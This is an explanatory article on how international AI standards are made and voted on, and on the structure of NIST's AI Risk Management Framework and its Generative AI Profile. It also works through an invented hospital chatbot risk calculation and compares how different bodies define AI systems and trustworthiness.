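# NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and International Technical Standards for AI

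## What is a technical standard, and who writes standards for AI?

A technical standard is a published document that sets common terms, methods or requirements, agreed through a recognised organisation's set procedure. Standards govern screw threads, the size of shipping containers and the radio signals of wireless routers. Since 2017 an international committee has also been writing them for artificial intelligence (AI). These cover matters such as what counts as an AI system, how to measure a model's errors, and how a company should manage the systems it builds or buys. Two documents come up most often. One is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 and which is not a standard in the strict sense. The other is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, published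 in December 2023.

The strict sense of "standard" comes from a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued in 2004 and still use. The IEC's online dictionary reproduces the definition in Electropedia's *standard* (2013). A standard in this sense sets out rules, advice or features that many people can apply repeatedly, and it must be "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Whether a document qualifies depends mostly on how it was approved, so a glossary can become a standard if enough national delegations vote for it, but a company's own test for dangerous behaviour in chatbots is not one, even if the test is excellent. A note to the definition adds that standards should rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience", which is difficult in a field as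 young as AI.

Several other kinds of document are easily confused with standards. A guideline is advice that one organisation issues on its own authority. In *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), the slides for a public webinar, NIST classes its own voluntary publications as guidelines and reserves "standards" for documents that go through consensus and formal approval. A framework organises a subject and lists what to attend to. It can also be a standard, depending on who agreed to it, but the AI RMF is a guideline. A regulation is binding law. A company's pledge, such as a developer's published safety policy, is a promise that the company writes, interprets and can change on its own.

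These boundaries can change. The World Bank notes in its 2025 report on standards that most standards are voluntary but become mandatory when lawmakers write them into law or the parties to a contract agree to them. The text of the standard may stay the same when this happens.

### Four kinds of AI standard

ISO and IEC jointly run SC 42, the subcommittee responsible for most international AI standards. ISO's published list of SC 42 projects had around a hundred entries in June 2026, and they fall roughly into four kinds.

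Terminology standards define what words mean. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, which defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". NIST quotes this definition alongside one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives". A system whose goals nobody wrote down fits the OECD definition better, so a small difference in wording can determine which systems a document covers.

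Standards for measurement and testing describe how to obtain a result that others can compare with their own. ISO/IEC 4213, for example, gives methods for measuring the performance of systems that sort items into classes, but does not set a score they must reach. A new version under development extends it to other tasks, such as recommendation.

A management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. Auditors examine the organisation's policies, responsibilities and records, and a company can meet the standard without any of its products passing a specific test.

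Finally, product requirements apply to the system itself. They are probably what most people imagine when they hear the word "standard", but they are scarce. The clearest case in SC 42's list is ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, which will set requirements for AI in functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system, such as an automatic brake, working properly. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft. TS stands for Technical Specification, a lesser kind of document that ISO and IEC use for, among other things, subjects still under development.

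The shortage has a technical cause as well as a political one, because standards bodies cannot write sound requirements for properties that nobody can yet measure. After consulting companies and researchers, NIST judged terminology, testing methods and security ready for standardisation. It said interpretability and explainability, the attempts to find out why a model produces a given output, need significant foundational work first.

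### Who votes in ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC have national members. The US member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation. Its British and German counterparts are the British Standards Institution (BSI) and DIN. SC 42 is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, according to ISO. According to ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), 52 national bodies had joined SC 42.

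A national body joins a committee either as a participating member, which must vote and contribute, or as an observer, which may comment and attend meetings. ISO and IEC's shared rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), gives each country one vote in joint committees. The United States, home to several leading AI developers, therefore has the same formal weight in SC 42 as the smallest participating country.

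Companies have no vote, but their employees do much of the writing. National bodies appoint experts to the working groups that draft the standards, and these experts act in a personal capacity. Organisations with liaison status can also follow the work and send people. SC 42's liaisons include the OECD, the European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. So influence over a text depends heavily on who can spare skilled staff for years of meetings, even though each country has one vote.

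NIST has no separate vote either. It calls itself a "nonregulatory agency" of the US Department of Commerce, so it can advise companies about AI but cannot order them to do anything. (The US government's official term for AI has been "super intelligence" since 29 September 2026, and NIST's *Super intelligence* page now carries that name.) In the American standards system, government agencies are one group of stakeholders among many. NIST coordinates the federal agencies, does research that standards can later draw on, and sends experts to SC 42, where it supplies the editor for a planned standard on reporting AI incidents.

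### Consensus, and the road to publication

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with a stake in the matter, reached through a process that tries to hear every side and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not mean unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether opposition is sustained and whether it comes from an important enough group. If so, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but need not succeed. The objector can appeal but has no veto.

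That leaves a lot to the chair's judgement and lets work proceed over the objections of large countries. At a meeting in Versailles in October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) resolved to hold a ballot on a proposed template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. Germany and the United Kingdom objected, and Australia and Brazil abstained. By June 2026 the project had become a committee draft.

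An international standard normally passes through the following stages. The periods come from the 2026 *Directives*, which came into force on 5 October 2026.

| Stage | What happens | Formal period |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start; two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five, depending on the committee's size, must commit experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
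| Preparatory | A working group writes a working draft | None |
| Committee | National bodies comment on a committee draft, and the chair judges whether consensus exists | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote on the enquiry draft and send comments | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies can vote on the final draft, which can no longer change technically | 6 weeks |
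| Publication | The central offices correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

A chair can omit the committee stage when the experts already agree, and a draft that passes the enquiry vote without needing technical changes goes straight to publication.

At the enquiry and approval stages, voting thresholds replace the chair's judgement. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Countries that only observed the drafting can also vote, and their votes can decide the result. Suppose that 30 participating members vote, 20 for and 10 against, and no one else does. The draft meets the two-thirds test but fails because a third of all votes are negative. If ten observers had also voted in favour, exactly a quarter of all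 votes would have been negative and the draft would have passed.

The shortest formal periods in the table add up to 40 weeks. Committees spend most of a project drafting and answering comments, and they must answer every comment they receive. ISO (2026) told its members in a letter of 1 May that it would automatically cancel any project that did not reach the approval stage within 36 months, with a single extension of up to 12 months for international standards.

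ISO/IEC 42001 shows how long the later stages can take. The British public could comment on the enquiry draft until 2 January 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub, a UK information service. The final draft came out on 22 September, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023) gives the publication date as 17 December, almost a year after comments closed on a text that was already largely written. Adding generative AI to the official vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, has taken longer. In April 2024 SC 42 set a 36-month schedule for the amendment, with publication due on 26 October 2026. By June 2026 the enquiry vote had closed, but the amendment had not reached the approval stage.

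NIST is trying to make standards development faster and open to more people. Companies and researchers had asked for both, but they are hard to achieve together. Under its "zero drafts" project, NIST collects comments from anyone interested, writes a nearly complete text, and then submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The project's page dates from March 2025, and the first full draft, on public documentation of AI models and datasets, appeared in July 2026. Those sixteen months passed before any standards body had begun its own process, so it is not yet clear that the method saves time overall.

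### European bodies, IEEE and ITU

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) write European standards, and their joint committee for AI is JTC 21. National standards bodies vote here too, but their formal votes on European standards are weighted to reflect the size of their country. These votes also have greater consequences, because members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt every European standard and withdraw national standards that conflict with it, while ISO members may choose whether to adopt an international standard as a national one. Some European standards become harmonised standards, which support EU laws.

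The layers share a good deal of text. For example, JTC 21 is processing ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard. The German project page, DIN's *Information technology*, lists three groups responsible for it: a national committee, a working group of JTC 21 and a working group of SC 42.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with no national delegations. Individuals vote on most of its standards, and companies or other organisations vote on the rest. To pass, a standard needs ballots from at least 75% of the balloting group and approval from 75% of those voting yes or no. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency that calls its standards Recommendations. Companies can join and help to draft them, but member states decide on any Recommendation with policy or regulatory implications. Governments therefore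 have a more direct role in the ITU than in ISO, where a national body may be a private organisation like ANSI.

### Checking against a standard

Conformity assessment is any procedure that checks whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard. A developer may do it alone and declare the result, a customer may do it before buying, or both may leave it to an independent party. Testing means measuring a product by a defined method, usually in a laboratory. Certification is a written statement by an outside auditor that something meets a standard's requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Accreditation is confirmation by a recognised authority, after an examination, that an auditor or laboratory is competent. For AI management systems, SC 42 has published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for auditors. According to Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006*, its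 purpose is to make certificates from different auditors comparable. A certificate covers only what its standard covers, so certification of a management process does not show that a model has been tested.

### Why governments lean on these documents

Trade law is one reason. Nearly 90% of world trade is subject to measures other than tariffs, and the World Bank links most of these to standards. If each country wrote its own technical rules, an exporter would have to redesign and retest a product for every market. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade therefore requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows an international standard and pursues one of the aims listed in the agreement,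 such as safety, is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

A WTO committee has set six principles for what makes a standard international. ISO/IEC list them as transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Because the principles describe a process and don't name any organisation, IEEE can also present its standards as international. The underlying WTO agreement covers goods, so it is clearly relevant to a medical device or car that contains AI, but much less clearly to a chatbot offered as an online service.

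The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs U.S. federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of government-written ones. An agency may decline to use such a standard if it would conflict with the law or be impractical, but it must explain the decision to the White House budget office. Congress wanted to save the government the cost of maintaining its own specifications and save suppliers the cost of meeting two sets. The preference covers documents like ISO/IEC 42001 but not the AI RMF, because a federal agency wrote that framework and no consensus body has adopted it.

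## How does NIST's AI Risk Management Framework work?

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce a voluntary framework that organisations could use to manage the risks of AI. NIST wrote the AI RMF largely in public. NIST's *Executive Summary* lists a formal request for information, a concept paper, two drafts and three workshops, with public comment on the paper and both drafts. The drafts came out on 17 March and 18 August 2022, according to NIST's news archive, and the last workshop followed that October. The project's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, gives 26 January 2023 as the release date of version 1.0 and describes the process as "consensus-driven". "Consensus" means less here than it does at ISO, because no outside body voted on the text.

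NIST published version 1.0 of the framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in 2023 and is now rewriting it. The first part of the 42-page document explains AI risk and names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, such as safety and fairness. The second part contains the Core, a list of outcomes that an organisation should try to reach. NIST wrote the framework for "AI actors", an OECD term for everyone with an active role in an AI system's life cycle, so its audience includes a hospital that buys a chatbot as well as the company that trained the model.

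NIST already had frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy, but it says AI poses risks that call for another. The data behind an AI system can become outdated or stop matching the setting where people use the system. Large pre-trained models fail in ways that are hard to predict, and developers often cannot tell what to test. The older frameworks also did not adequately address harmful bias, generative AI, or attacks that extract a model or its training data.

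### Risk, harm and tolerance

NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be, but gives no formula for combining them. The simplest formula multiplies them, so a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss and a 0.01% chance of a $1 million loss both come to an expected loss of $100. An organisation may still have good reason to treat these risks differently, particularly if the larger harm is a death, and NIST leaves the weighting to the organisation.

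The harms fall into three groups. Harm to people includes injury, lost rights, discrimination against a community and damage to society. Harm to an organisation may be a security breach, a financial loss or a damaged reputation. Harm to an ecosystem affects things that many others depend on, such as supply chains, the financial system or the natural environment. The grouping matters because a company's ordinary risk register tends to cover harm to the organisation well and the other two groups badly.

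NIST acknowledges that likelihood and magnitude are both hard to estimate for AI. A developer may measure risk differently from its customer, or may not disclose its method. Laboratory results may not hold once people use the system in the real world. If a system replaces human work, evaluating it requires knowing how well people did that work, which often nobody has measured. NIST also warns that a failure to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is either high or low.

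Much of the framework depends on "risk tolerance", an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST does not prescribe a level, but it says development and deployment should stop safely when a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", such as when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or there is catastrophic risk. This is the firmest language in the document, though NIST does not define "severe" or "catastrophic".

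### The four functions

The framework's Core has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), which are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome but not how to achieve it. Under Measure 2.11, for example, an organization evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, but it can choose which tests to use.

**Govern** has 6 categories and 19 subcategories. It concerns the organisation as a whole, while the other functions usually apply to one AI system at a time. Under Govern 1.6, the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems and resources this work according to its priorities. Govern 2.3 makes senior executives responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Govern 6.2 covers contingency plans for the failure of a supplier's data or AI system that the organisation considers high-risk. It applies widely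 because most organisations buy at least part of their AI from someone else.

**Map** has 5 categories and 18 subcategories, and is meant to establish what the system is for and what could go wrong. Map 1.1 covers the intended purpose, the users and the setting. Map 2.2 covers the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output. Under Map 5.1, the organisation estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, good or bad, using evidence such as incident reports and past uses of similar systems. By the end of Map, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US advocacy group the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), notes that Map includes recommendations to pursue solutions without AI where these are more trustworthy, and to stop deploying a system that exceeds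 the organisation's maximum risk tolerance.

**Measure** is the largest function, with 4 categories and 22 subcategories, 13 of which belong to a single category on testing for trustworthiness. Under Measure 1.1, organisations should start with the most significant risks and document any that they will not or cannot measure. Measure 2.3 calls for evidence of performance in conditions similar to those of actual use. Measure 1.3 calls for assessment by independent outsiders or by internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, so an organisation can meet it using its own staff.

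In **Manage**, which has 4 categories and 13 subcategories, the organisation acts on what it has found. Under Manage 1.1, it decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead with it. Under Manage 1.3, it plans a response to each high-priority risk, which can be to reduce the risk, transfer it (to an insurer, for example), avoid it or accept it. Under Manage 2.4, it sets up a way to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use and decides who is responsible for doing so.

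NIST expects most users to set up Govern first, then Map, and then Measure or Manage. It doesn't require this order, and an organisation may use only some of the categories. Organisations are also supposed to repeat the work, because a system that was safe at launch may not stay safe as its users and data change.

### The Playbook and profiles

The framework lists outcomes, such as "risk tolerances are determined and documented", with little detail on how to achieve them. NIST's companion website, the Playbook, suggests actions for every subcategory. Each entry in the Playbook's *Manage* pages has a short explanation, a list of actions, questions to answer in the organisation's records, and further reading. The entry for Manage 1.4, on risks that remain after treatment, suggests recording which risks the organisation has accepted or transferred. It also suggests telling buyers about known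 limitations and what safe operation requires.

The Playbook, like the framework, is voluntary. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like. NIST's *Playbook FAQ* explains that the suggestions are "specific but not too granular" so that they remain non-prescriptive. NIST had planned to update the Playbook about twice a year and said there would never be a final version. It now says it will update the Playbook after revising the framework.

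A profile adapts the Core to one technology, sector or use. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. An organisation can also write a "current" profile of how it manages AI now and a "target" profile of how it wants to manage it, then plan how to close the gaps. NIST doesn't require a template, and other bodies can write profiles too. The US State Department published one on AI and human rights, which NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), an earlier copy of the home page, describes as a practical guide for governments, companies and civil society.

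### The Generative AI Profile

NIST published the most detailed profile, NIST AI 600-1, in July 2024 under an executive order that President Biden had issued the year before. The document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is usually called the Generative AI Profile and covers systems that produce text, images, audio or video. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

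| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence, often called hallucination |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice to self-harm or break the law |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data, or identification of people in anonymised data |
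| Environmental impacts | Effects on ecosystems of the computing needed to train and run models |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, uneven performance between groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, unwarranted aversion to it, or emotional entanglement with it |
| Information integrity | Easier production of false or misleading content, deliberate or not |
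| Information security | Easier hacking with the help of AI, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or badly vetted data, models and software from suppliers |

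The profile then lists 212 suggested actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Each has a code that ties it to a subcategory, and is labelled with the risks it addresses. Some are concrete, such as checking the sources that a system cites, both before and after release (MS-2.5-003), and protecting whistleblowers who report a well-substantiated danger to public safety (GV-2.1-005). Another is to have a plan, before developing highly capable models, for testing whether they could assist with weapons or cyberattacks (GV-1.3-003). Others are closer to reminders, such as including relevant AI actors when identifying risks.

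The profile's coverage is uneven because the public working group behind it concentrated on four topics: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and content provenance, which means tracing where a piece of digital material came from. Provenance comes up repeatedly, while 23 of the 72 subcategories, including Map 1.5 on setting a risk tolerance, have no actions. NIST said it might add actions for these subcategories later.

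NIST also limited the profile to risks for which evidence existed at the time, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. It cited research on biological weapons in which language models gave planners little more help than a search engine did, but it recommended continued monitoring of this risk. Those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, which were far weaker than the ones on sale at the end of 2026, so the studies provide little evidence about current systems.

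According to the profile, passing a professional licensing exam written for humans does not guarantee that a model is valid or reliable in that profession, and benchmark results may not carry over to real use. Until better methods exist, NIST recommends supplementing existing tests with field tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

### A profile for critical infrastructure

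On 7 April 2026 NIST announced work on another profile, for critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives energy, water and transportation as example sectors. The plan, Sheh and Stanley's two-page *Concept Note* (2026), describes AI agents that respond to cyberattacks, systems that monitor industrial plants, and autonomous vehicles with a fail-safe controller.

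Infrastructure operators have stricter needs than most users of AI. Sheh and Stanley mention deterministic behaviour, where the same input always gives the same result, and graceful degradation, where a system in trouble loses performance gradually instead of collapsing. Deterministic behaviour is difficult for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. The profile should also help operators turn such needs into requirements for suppliers. That would be useful, because an electricity company that can state precisely what it needs is in a better position to refuse a product that falls short. The note sets out aims but does not yet give guidance. It asks for examples of use, points of confusion and gaps in existing advice, and NIST's *Concept Note* page invites operators and suppliers to join a "community of interest" to comment on the work.

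### An invented example: a hospital chatbot

The following case is invented, including all the numbers. A hospital wants to use a chatbot to draft replies to patients' messages, about 5,000 a week. A staff member will read every draft before it is sent. The managers decide to follow the AI RMF.

They begin by entering the chatbot in the hospital's inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6) and making the medical director responsible for decisions about its risks (Govern 2.3). Next they write down that it will draft answers to questions about appointments, medicines and test results, but will not send anything itself (Map 1.1). They define the staff check as the form of human oversight (Map 3.5). They also list what could go wrong. The worst outcome they identify is a reply with a serious error, such as a wrong dose or a failure to tell someone with chest pain to seek help, and they record how likely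 and harmful they think this is (Map 5.1).

The hospital then tests the chatbot on 1,000 real messages from earlier months, so that conditions resemble those of actual use (Measure 2.3). Doctors who had no part in setting up the system grade the drafts (Measure 1.3) and find serious errors in 12 of them. That is a rate of 1.2%, or about 60 drafts in a normal week:

5,000 × 12/1,000 = 60

If staff catch 90% of these, the remaining 10% reach patients:

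60 × 0.10 = 6 a week, or about 310 a year

Both the error rate and the catch rate are uncertain. The sample contained only 12 errors, so the true error rate could plausibly be between about 0.6% and 2.1%, which would mean 3 to 10 serious errors reaching patients each week. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 80%, the weekly figure would double to 12. This could easily happen, because people who see mostly good drafts tend to stop reading them closely. The Generative AI Profile describes this excessive deference to automated systems as "automation bias". The hospital should therefore measure the catch rate on its own wards, and keep measuring it once the system is in use (Measure 2.4).

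Now the managers must respond to the risk (Manage 1.3). They could reduce it by having a second person check replies about medicines, avoid part of it by limiting the chatbot to appointments, or accept it. They document whatever risk remains (Manage 1.4). They also give someone the authority and the means to switch the chatbot off (Manage 2.4), and they prepare to tell patients about errors that affect them (Manage 4.3).

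The last decision is whether to launch the chatbot with six serious errors a week (Manage 1.1). Measure 2.6 calls for evidence that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, which the organisation sets itself under Map 1.5. The Playbook's entry for Map 1.5, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, suggests identifying a maximum level of risk above which the system will not be deployed, but the hospital has to choose the figure. Two hospitals with identical results could both follow the framework correctly and decide differently, because a limit of ten errors a week would allow the launch and a limit of one would not.

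A comparison with current practice would help. If overworked staff who write every reply themselves already make ten serious errors a week, the chatbot is an improvement, but if they make two, it triples the number. NIST recognises the need for a human baseline and, under Manage 2.1, asks organisations to consider workable alternatives without AI. The comparison would show the hospital which option is safer, but not whether that option is safe enough.

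### The missing pass mark

This example points to the main criticism of the AI RMF, which is that it sets no thresholds, requires no particular test and leads to no certificate. Logicalis, an IT services company, observes in *Why Defining Acceptable AI Risk Changes Governance* (2026) that where nobody has defined acceptable risk, teams make their own assumptions and well-intentioned departments reach inconsistent decisions. A vendor's article is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is believable. In the invented hospital, the paediatric and cancer departments might well choose different limits if the managers had not set one for everybody.

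NIST deliberately left risk tolerance to the user. It argues that acceptable risk is "highly contextual" and depends on the application. An error rate that is harmless in a film recommender could be disastrous in a system that reads X-rays. Tolerance also depends on the law, an organisation's priorities and resources, and social norms that change over time. NIST tells organisations to follow their sector's existing rules on risk and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves only where there are none. UC Berkeley researchers who commented on the second draft agreed that the framework could help users rank risks and decide which were most urgent without prescribing a tolerance.

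This is a good argument against one threshold for all AI, but a weaker one against having any thresholds, because a profile for a single use could contain a number, or at least a method for reaching one. NIST could have tried this in the Generative AI Profile, although that profile covers a technology with many uses. Instead, NIST tells organisations to establish their own minimum thresholds (action GV-1.3-002). The lack of reliable measurements is probably a better reason for not setting thresholds. A limit on confabulation would mean little if two laboratories could test the same model and get very different rates. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some settings while the difficulties in specifying tolerances remain unresolved.

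The framework does not require specific tests. A developer can satisfy Measure 2.11 by evaluating fairness with a demanding method or a lenient one, as long as it documents the results. Readers of that documentation can judge the choice of method, but the framework does not require anyone to publish it. Two companies may therefore both report that they have evaluated their systems for bias, with results that nobody can compare.

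The AI RMF has no fixed set of requirements to certify a company against, because users may choose which categories to apply. A company can truthfully say it uses the framework whether it has adopted ten subcategories or all 72. To judge this claim, a customer has to ask which outcomes the company worked towards, how it tested them, and what level of risk it decided to accept.

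## What do standards bodies mean by trustworthy and safe AI?

The AI RMF lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, but it names the properties an organisation should test for. ISO and IEC, the European Union and the European standards bodies have their own lists. These lists overlap a good deal, though some words mean different things in different documents. A company that sells one product in the United States and Europe may therefore have to show that the product is "safe" or "transparent" in two senses.

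### What counts as an AI system

Most current definitions of an AI system go back to the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. It described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet human-defined objectives, and so influences a real or virtual environment. Member countries approved a revision in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) then published an explanatory memorandum. In the revised definition on the OECD's AI policy website, objectives can be "explicit or implicit", "content" is added to the outputs, and the system "infers, from the input it receives" how to produce them. Article 3(1) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act uses nearly the same words.

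| Text | Objectives | Must the system infer? | Names "content" as an output? | Influence on an environment | Adapting after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | No | No | Included | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Human-defined | No | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI RMF 1.0, 2023 | "Given", by anyone or anything | No | No | Included | Not mentioned |
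| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Yes | Possible | Varies between systems |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible, not required |

The word "infers" in the newer OECD and EU definitions makes the largest difference. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 19°C has an objective chosen by humans, and its output changes the temperature of a room. On a literal reading, it therefore meets the OECD's 2019 definition and the one in the AI RMF. It also meets the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, as iTeh Standards reproduces it. Under a note to that definition, the system "can use" AI techniques but doesn't have to, and the standard in turn defines AI as the research and development of AI systems. The thermostat doesn't meet the newer OECD and EU definitions because it follows a rule set by its manufacturer and infers nothing. Systems without machine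 learning can still qualify. The OECD counts knowledge-based techniques as AI, and ISO/IEC 22989 treats an expert system, which derives answers from knowledge that human experts supplied, as a type of AI system.

The other differences are smaller. NIST adapted its definition from the OECD and ISO/IEC texts but dropped "human-defined", so a goal that a model learned during training can count as an objective. NIST's list of outputs omits content, although the framework came out two months after ChatGPT. A text generator still qualifies as an AI system, because "such as" shows that the list is not exhaustive.

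"Autonomy" has two different meanings. In the OECD and EU texts it is a matter of degree, and the introductory recitals of the AI Act explain it as some independence from human involvement. In ISO/IEC 22989 only a system that can change "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight is autonomous. The ISO/IEC definition of an AI system therefore refers to levels of automation instead. A manufacturer that calls its delivery robot autonomous is probably using the word correctly in the EU's sense but not in ISO's. ISO/IEC 22989 also defines artificial general intelligence as a system that handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, which the leading chatbots of 2026 do easily. According to a note in the standard, people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform every task a human can.

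European standards contain both definitions of an AI system. CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 22989 "without any modification" in June 2023, according to iTeh Standards, a year before the AI Act became law. CEN's draft standard prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, instead uses the Act's definition, but changes "may" to "can", since standards reserve "may" for permission, and adds a note that some AI systems cannot adapt after deployment. The Act's wording determines which systems the law covers, so a company that compiled its inventory with the ISO/IEC definition could include a few devices that the law doesn't cover. The ISO/IEC text may still change, as ISO lists a second amendment in development besides the one on generative AI.

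All these definitions describe a system, which includes more than a model. In a chatbot, the model is the trained network, and the system also includes the interface, the filters and any tools the chatbot can use. The same model can therefore be part of both a safe system and an unsafe one.

### Trustworthiness: one definition and several lists

ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 technical report on trustworthiness in AI, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness that is not limited to AI, use this definition with at most minor changes. Under it, a chatbot that behaves perfectly is not trustworthy if nobody can check its behaviour. Its requirements depend largely on what stakeholders expect. A bank and its borrowers expect different things from a credit model, and the definition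 does not settle whose expectations come first.

ISO and IEC give examples of the properties that make up trustworthiness, but these vary from one document to the next. TS 5723 includes accuracy, authenticity and usability. ISO/IEC 22989 has separate clauses on robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness. The standard is not entirely consistent, because its introduction lists trustworthiness alongside robustness and reliability, while later clauses treat those two as parts of trustworthiness.

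NIST gives no one-line definition. It calls trustworthiness a "social concept" that comes in degrees, and names seven characteristics:

- Valid and reliable: evidence confirms that the system suits its intended use, and it keeps performing as required over time. NIST treats this as a necessary condition for trustworthiness.
- Safe: the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
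- Secure and resilient: it resists attacks and unauthorised use, and it recovers from unexpected events or degrades gracefully.
- Accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results. NIST connects this characteristic to all the others.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what that output means.
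- Privacy-enhanced: its design protects values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal information.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisation deals with discrimination and with unequal effects on different groups.

This list comes from version 1.0 of the framework. On 9 December, NIST (2026) published a draft of the successor, SI RMF 2.0, for comment.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, approached the subject through ethics. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

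Part 1 of the draft European standard prEN 18229, "AI trustworthiness framework", covers only logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. CEN put it out for comment in May 2026. It defines about 25 terms but does not define "trustworthiness". JTC 21 planned for the wider series to also cover transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

The requirements in Part 1 are more specific than anything in the other lists. An AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. These events include changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy and security status, as well as expected changes that fail to happen. The logs should let the provider or a public authority reconstruct how the system was working and verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. The provider chooses the level of traceability based on what could go wrong. If the harm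 would be irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its origin. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features have further requirements, such as recording the period of use, the reference database and the people who reviewed the result.

| Property | NIST, AI RMF 1.0 | ISO/IEC texts | EU expert group | prEN 18229 |
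|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and accuracy | Listed | Listed | Part of technical robustness | Accuracy planned; Part 1 logs changes in it |
| Safety | Listed | Listed | Listed with robustness | The reason for much of the logging |
| Security and resilience | Listed | Listed | Part of technical robustness | Part 1 logs changes in security status |
| Transparency | Listed with accountability | Listed | Listed | Planned |
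| Accountability | Listed with transparency | Listed | Listed | Supported by traceability |
| Explainability | Listed | Listed | Part of transparency | No separate heading in Part 1 |
| Privacy | Listed | Listed | Listed | Part 1 covers privacy of the logs |
| Fairness and bias | Listed | Listed | Listed | No separate heading in Part 1 |
| Human oversight | In the Core, not a characteristic | Nearest term is controllability | Listed | Planned |
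| Societal and environmental well-being | In the Core, not a characteristic | Discussed apart from trustworthiness | Listed | Absent from Part 1 |
| Predictability, authenticity, usability | Not listed | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |

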